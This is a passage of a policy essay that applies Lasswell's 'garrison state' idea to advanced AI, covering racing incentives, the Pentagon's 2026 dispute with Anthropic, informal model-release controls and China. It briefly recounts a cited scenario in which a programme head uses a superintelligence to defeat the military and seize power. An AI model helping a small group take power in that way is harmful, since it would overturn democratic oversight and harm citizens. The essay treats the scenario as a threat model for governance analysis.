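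Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the state should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. This low threshold depends on the payoffs. If being the only one to hold back scored −50 instead of 0, the state would need to be about 86% confident that its rival would hold back. States that fear for their survival may well assign payoffs like these.

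In such a game, the incentives are real, but talk still matters because it changes what each side expects the other to do. Aschenbrenner's critics are right that a new story cannot remove the temptation to race, but a frightening story can lead two states to race when both would otherwise have held back. Lasswell described a future in the hope that readers would prevent it, whereas Aschenbrenner told his readers to prepare for one and so, if Futerman is right, made it more likely.

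### Power abroad and power at home

The part of Aschenbrenner's case most relevant to the garrison state is his trust in the Framers. Katzke and Futerman challenge that trust. They accept his military premise that superintelligence would give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else, but argue that the few people controlling it would then also dominate their own country. Those in control might be a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, and any of them would find a coup far easier. Racing increases the danger because a rushed project works in secret and without public input.

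*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which the head of a superintelligence programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, decides to seize power. The president orders the military to capture the data centres, but the AI defeats the military. Congress can order DARPA to hand the system over, but it cannot enforce the order.

Katzke and Futerman assume the military premise for the sake of argument. They say it would need a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or sabotage gradual gains. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, treats such a "wonder weapon" as possible but not a given. Abiri's figures suggest a close race, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a gap on tests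 of existing models is weak evidence about a sudden leap later.

Power over other countries also does not automatically bring power at home. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this gave Truman no hold over Congress because he could not use the bombs to arrest its members. Superintelligence would be different because it could also watch people, plan arrests and run the machines that carry them out. But its controllers would need access to cameras, police systems and weapons, which other officials could withhold for a while.

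But the domestic danger may not depend on how much military value AI has. Legislators and protesters have no nuclear deterrent, so a system far too weak to defeat China might be strong enough to defeat them. Someone who thinks Aschenbrenner exaggerates AI's military value therefore shouldn't dismiss the worry about power at home for that reason.

The remaining assumption is that a small group can make the AI do whatever the group wants. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a safe system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Designers could also require several branches of government to approve its most dangerous uses. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone would get this right in a race. Their argument is strongest here because it depends only on haste and secrecy, and a project like Aschenbrenner's would have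 plenty of both. Friedberg credited the separation of powers with restraining the Cold War state. That restraint worked largely because Congress could refuse money and conscripts, and a finished superintelligence might need little of either.

### Keeping the government out

None of this shows that governments should or could stay away from advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued in 2025 that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security". Governments already see AI as a way to gain military dominance, and companies cannot change that by pausing or by shutting officials out. The same systems could also help terrorists engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid, and protecting people from such attacks is an ordinary duty of the state.

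Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want a race, which they think endangers every state. They propose deterrence, with each power able to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Treating AI as a security matter therefore need not mean adopting Aschenbrenner's project. Deterrence still has a drawback from Lasswell's point of view, because rivals who threaten each other's data centres always expect an attack, and in his account permanent danger drew soldiers into managing civilian life.

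Private control has its own dangers. Severini (2026) argues in *War by Other Means* that robotic warfare is moving the basis of state power from citizens to the companies that make the machines. He reports that during the recent war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the "subscription tier" for controlling unmanned munitions, and each drone ended up costing twice as much. He thinks nationalization would not help, because the companies' value lies in their ability to innovate and their staff could leave. In Lasswell's terms, the specialists on bargaining seem to hold considerable power in this account.

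A company's independence can also check the government's power. In February 2026, the administration blacklisted Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). But nobody elects the people who run AI companies, and another company may accept what one refuses. The danger that Katzke and Futerman describe comes from a small group having sole control, so it exists whether that group is in the military or a company.

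### Armies that cannot refuse

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automated police and armies would remove the discretion of those who now serve in them. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a police officer can choose to ignore an offense. Severini makes a similar point about war, writing that draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny are "solved problems when robots predominate".

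Fully autonomous weapons do not predominate yet. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade used armed ground vehicles and drones to capture Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Soldiers piloted the machines remotely, and any of them could have refused. Severini notes that most such systems still need a constant link to an operator, although both sides have also used fully autonomous drones that killed people. For now, automation reduces the number of people whose refusal would matter but has not made refusal impossible.

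The rulers Lasswell imagined also had to keep up the morale of a whole industrial population, which is why they would give everyone work and narrow the spread of incomes. A government whose armies, police and factories were largely automated would have much less reason to maintain morale, so it could leave people idle and let incomes diverge. Neither Lasswell nor Severini draws this conclusion, but it follows from combining their arguments. Lasswell did expect something similar for unskilled workers, and advanced AI could put most of the population in their position.

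The inference fails if the machines still depend on many people. A state that needed large numbers of engineers, chip-makers and mechanics would have to keep them reasonably content, and a government facing real elections would also need voters. But if automation went far enough, specialists on violence could rule a country without a universal duty to work or a bunching of incomes. An observer relying on those two signs from Lasswell's description would fail to recognize that country as a garrison state.

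## Do government dealings with AI companies fit Lasswell's description?

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, then working on AI governance at the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would probably gain control over AI companies without buying or seizing them, which they called "soft nationalization". They did not recommend it. As worries about national security grew, officials would use one policy lever after another, such as monitoring a company's daily operations or restricting its customers. Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of these levers. They thought outright nationalization would come only as a last resort, because the companies were enormous, their AI work was hard to separate from the rest of their business, and American policymakers disliked the idea. An early objection was that these obstacles would matter little if officials became truly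 frightened of superintelligence.

Nobody has tested that objection yet, but the main prediction has held up well. In 2026 officials used contract terms, a blacklist, export controls and private requests. However, Cheng and Katzke assumed that the government would ask for limits on AI. In the year's biggest dispute, the Pentagon wanted to remove limits that a company wanted to keep.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

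Anthropic was already an established military supplier. According to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

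In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The requirement appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

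Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

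At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

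OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at almost the same time. The two sides had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Hegseth had told Amodei that plenty of other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and Hegseth's January memorandum left companies that wanted new contracts little choice.

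Hegseth had a serious argument, because civilian control of the military means that elected officials and the law, not suppliers, decide what soldiers may do. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but he objected that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Suppliers often decline a sale, and the customer can then buy elsewhere. The government went much further by trying to cut Anthropic off from thousands of private firms.

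### Two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27, 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the official rationale, a four-page memorandum, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government later backed away from that claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael had also emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin rejected a separate claim about the limits of presidential power, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

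Anthropic lost its Washington case, which concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* traces the case. In April the appeals court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend the company's designation as a supply chain risk, unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg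 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

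### Permission to release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable new models. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice it took both models away from the public until July 1.

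Benton Heath, a law professor writing in Just Security that June, predicted that the courts would quickly stop any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. So far the administration has not needed a formal one. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and on July 8 Axios reported that officials had cleared a general launch. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, stresses that OpenAI also knew what had just happened to Anthropic.

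The Center, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects chiefly to the secrecy and to the lack of any check by Congress or the courts. The James Madison Institute, on the free-market right, shares part of the worry, arguing that if a company earns nothing from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand almost anything in return. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

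Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August without publishing it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that two months later outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. In September the White House added an Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI in general. The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Outside auditors are common in civilian regulation and are not especially military.

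### The features one by one

The table compares these events with the signs in Lasswell's 1941 essay and, in its last row, with his later version.

| Lasswell's feature | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population lives with the danger of war | Partial | AI-assisted hacking can reach hospitals and power grids, but nobody has reorganized daily life around it as Britain did under bombing. |
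| Specialists on violence take the main decisions and choose their successors | Absent | An elected president and his civilian appointees took them. |
| Their rule is lasting, and people accept it as normal | Absent | Soldiers do not rule. The designation has no end date, but judges have already blocked one version of it. |
| Contested elections, a working legislature and independent associations have gone | Absent | Voters chose a new Congress in November 2026, though Congress has left AI policy largely to the president. |
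| Everyone must work for the state | Absent | Hegseth threatened to compel a company, and no individual faced forced labour. |
| Incomes bunch in the middle, above a caste of forced labourers | Absent | Government dealings with AI companies have done nothing to narrow incomes. |
| Production serves fighting first, and rulers hold back civilian consumption | Absent | AI companies build mainly for commercial customers. Officials withheld two models for 19 days because of a security risk, not to accustom the public to sacrifice. |
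| Military and managerial skills merge | Partial | Technology executives have become part-time officers. |
| Militarized civilians hold effective power behind democratic forms | Partial | Civilians put military freedom of action first, but their motives are in dispute. |

Lasswell's description fails most clearly on independent associations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, several technology trade groups, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. These groups and individuals openly opposed the Defense Secretary in court during a war. However, Lin found that the government's actions had discouraged others from speaking, so speaking out carries a risk for anyone who depends on federal contracts.

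Whether military and managerial skills are merging is harder to judge. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. The unit made officers of managers and did not teach management to career officers. The four executives advise the Army part-time and have no significant command, so their influence comes mainly from their civilian jobs. The unit fits Lasswell's prediction that the two kinds of skill would converge, but it doesn't suggest that soldiers are gaining power over business.

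The last row, on civilians who put fighting effectiveness first, is the hardest to judge. Hegseth chose complete military freedom over a contractual limit on surveillance of Americans. But he asked only for lawful uses, and may have thought the law protected Americans well enough.

Hegseth's motive matters too, and the two courts described it differently. If he feared that a supplier would fail him in wartime, he was reasoning as Lasswell's militarized civilians do. If he wanted to make an example of a critic, as Lin found, he was willing to take a model he admired away from his own forces to win a quarrel, which looks more like ordinary political revenge. The evidence in the California case favours Lin's account, since officials who believed Anthropic was a saboteur would hardly have kept negotiating with it. Katsas largely deferred to the Defense Secretary, holding that weighing the risks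 of a new technology was the Secretary's job.

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They chose to take part and may not speak for serving officers, but their brief further complicates the comparison with Lasswell's description, because some lifelong specialists on violence opposed a measure that civilians had adopted in the name of military need.

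### One dollar in fifty-five

The Pentagon reportedly requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026. That is about 1.8% of the roughly $740 billion in capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned for 2026.

The two figures measure slightly different things. The military request includes drones and other autonomous vehicles, and covers a year that began in October 2025. The company total includes warehouses and other assets that have little to do with AI. Even if the true military figure were three times as large, it would be less than 6% of what the four companies planned to spend.

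A gap that wide is good evidence that these companies are building mostly for commercial customers. It also means the Pentagon cannot steer them simply by threatening to buy less. In the Cold War contract state Friedberg described, the government paid for much of the research it wanted, whereas AI companies can now raise the money elsewhere.

Spending shares are much less useful for judging who would win a dispute. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, yet the company told the court that the February measures, if restored, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The potential loss was so much larger because Hegseth's ban extended to every firm that did business with the military. The export controls in June took two products off the market and required almost no public spending. Much of a government's power over a company comes from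 its authority to forbid things, which budgets don't measure.

### Absorption or dependence?

These events support two opposing readings. In the first, the military is absorbing the technology industry. Hegseth wrote his own terms into AI contracts, threatened to force a company to provide its product, and punished the one supplier that refused them. Executives accepted commissions as military officers, and developers began consulting the government before releasing models.

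On the other reading, the military has come to depend on firms it does not control. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act because he wanted Claude, and the Pentagon then needed months to remove Claude. By July 2026 almost 1.7 million people were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, according to a headline on the trade site Nextgov. The blacklist did not end the government's relationship with Anthropic. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the National Security Agency was already using it.

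Both readings are partly right, because the government can depend on the AI industry without depending on any one company. In February several firms could offer Hegseth models good enough for most purposes, so he could do without one of them. Mythos had few if any substitutes in April, and officials quickly resumed talks with Anthropic. Two months later the Commerce Department restricted the same model. Being hard to replace made Anthropic more valuable to the government and gave officials a stronger reason to control it.

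This suggests that competition between AI companies has a mixed effect on the danger Lasswell described. It prevents any one company from dictating terms to the state, but it lets the state replace a company that refuses to help with surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company with a long lead over its rivals could refuse more safely for a while, but it would also be the most likely target for the outright nationalization that Cheng and Katzke considered a last resort.

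### China

China is closer to Lasswell's party bureaucratic state, in which a party's organization men make the vital decisions, than to his garrison state. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping, its general secretary, chairs the commission that commands them. In October 2025 the party expelled General He Weidong, a vice-chairman of that commission, which suggests that soldiers do not choose their own leaders. The party also has far more authority over companies than Washington does. The James Madison Institute notes that the Chinese government can veto AI products and control their output. The government also encourages civilian firms to share technology with the armed forces, under a policy called military-civil fusion, which gives officers access to the firms' work without putting them in charge. But Lasswell's later version of the garrison state does not require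 generals to rule. If party leaders came to judge schools, factories and AI models mainly by their value in war, China could become a garrison state under its current civilian leaders.
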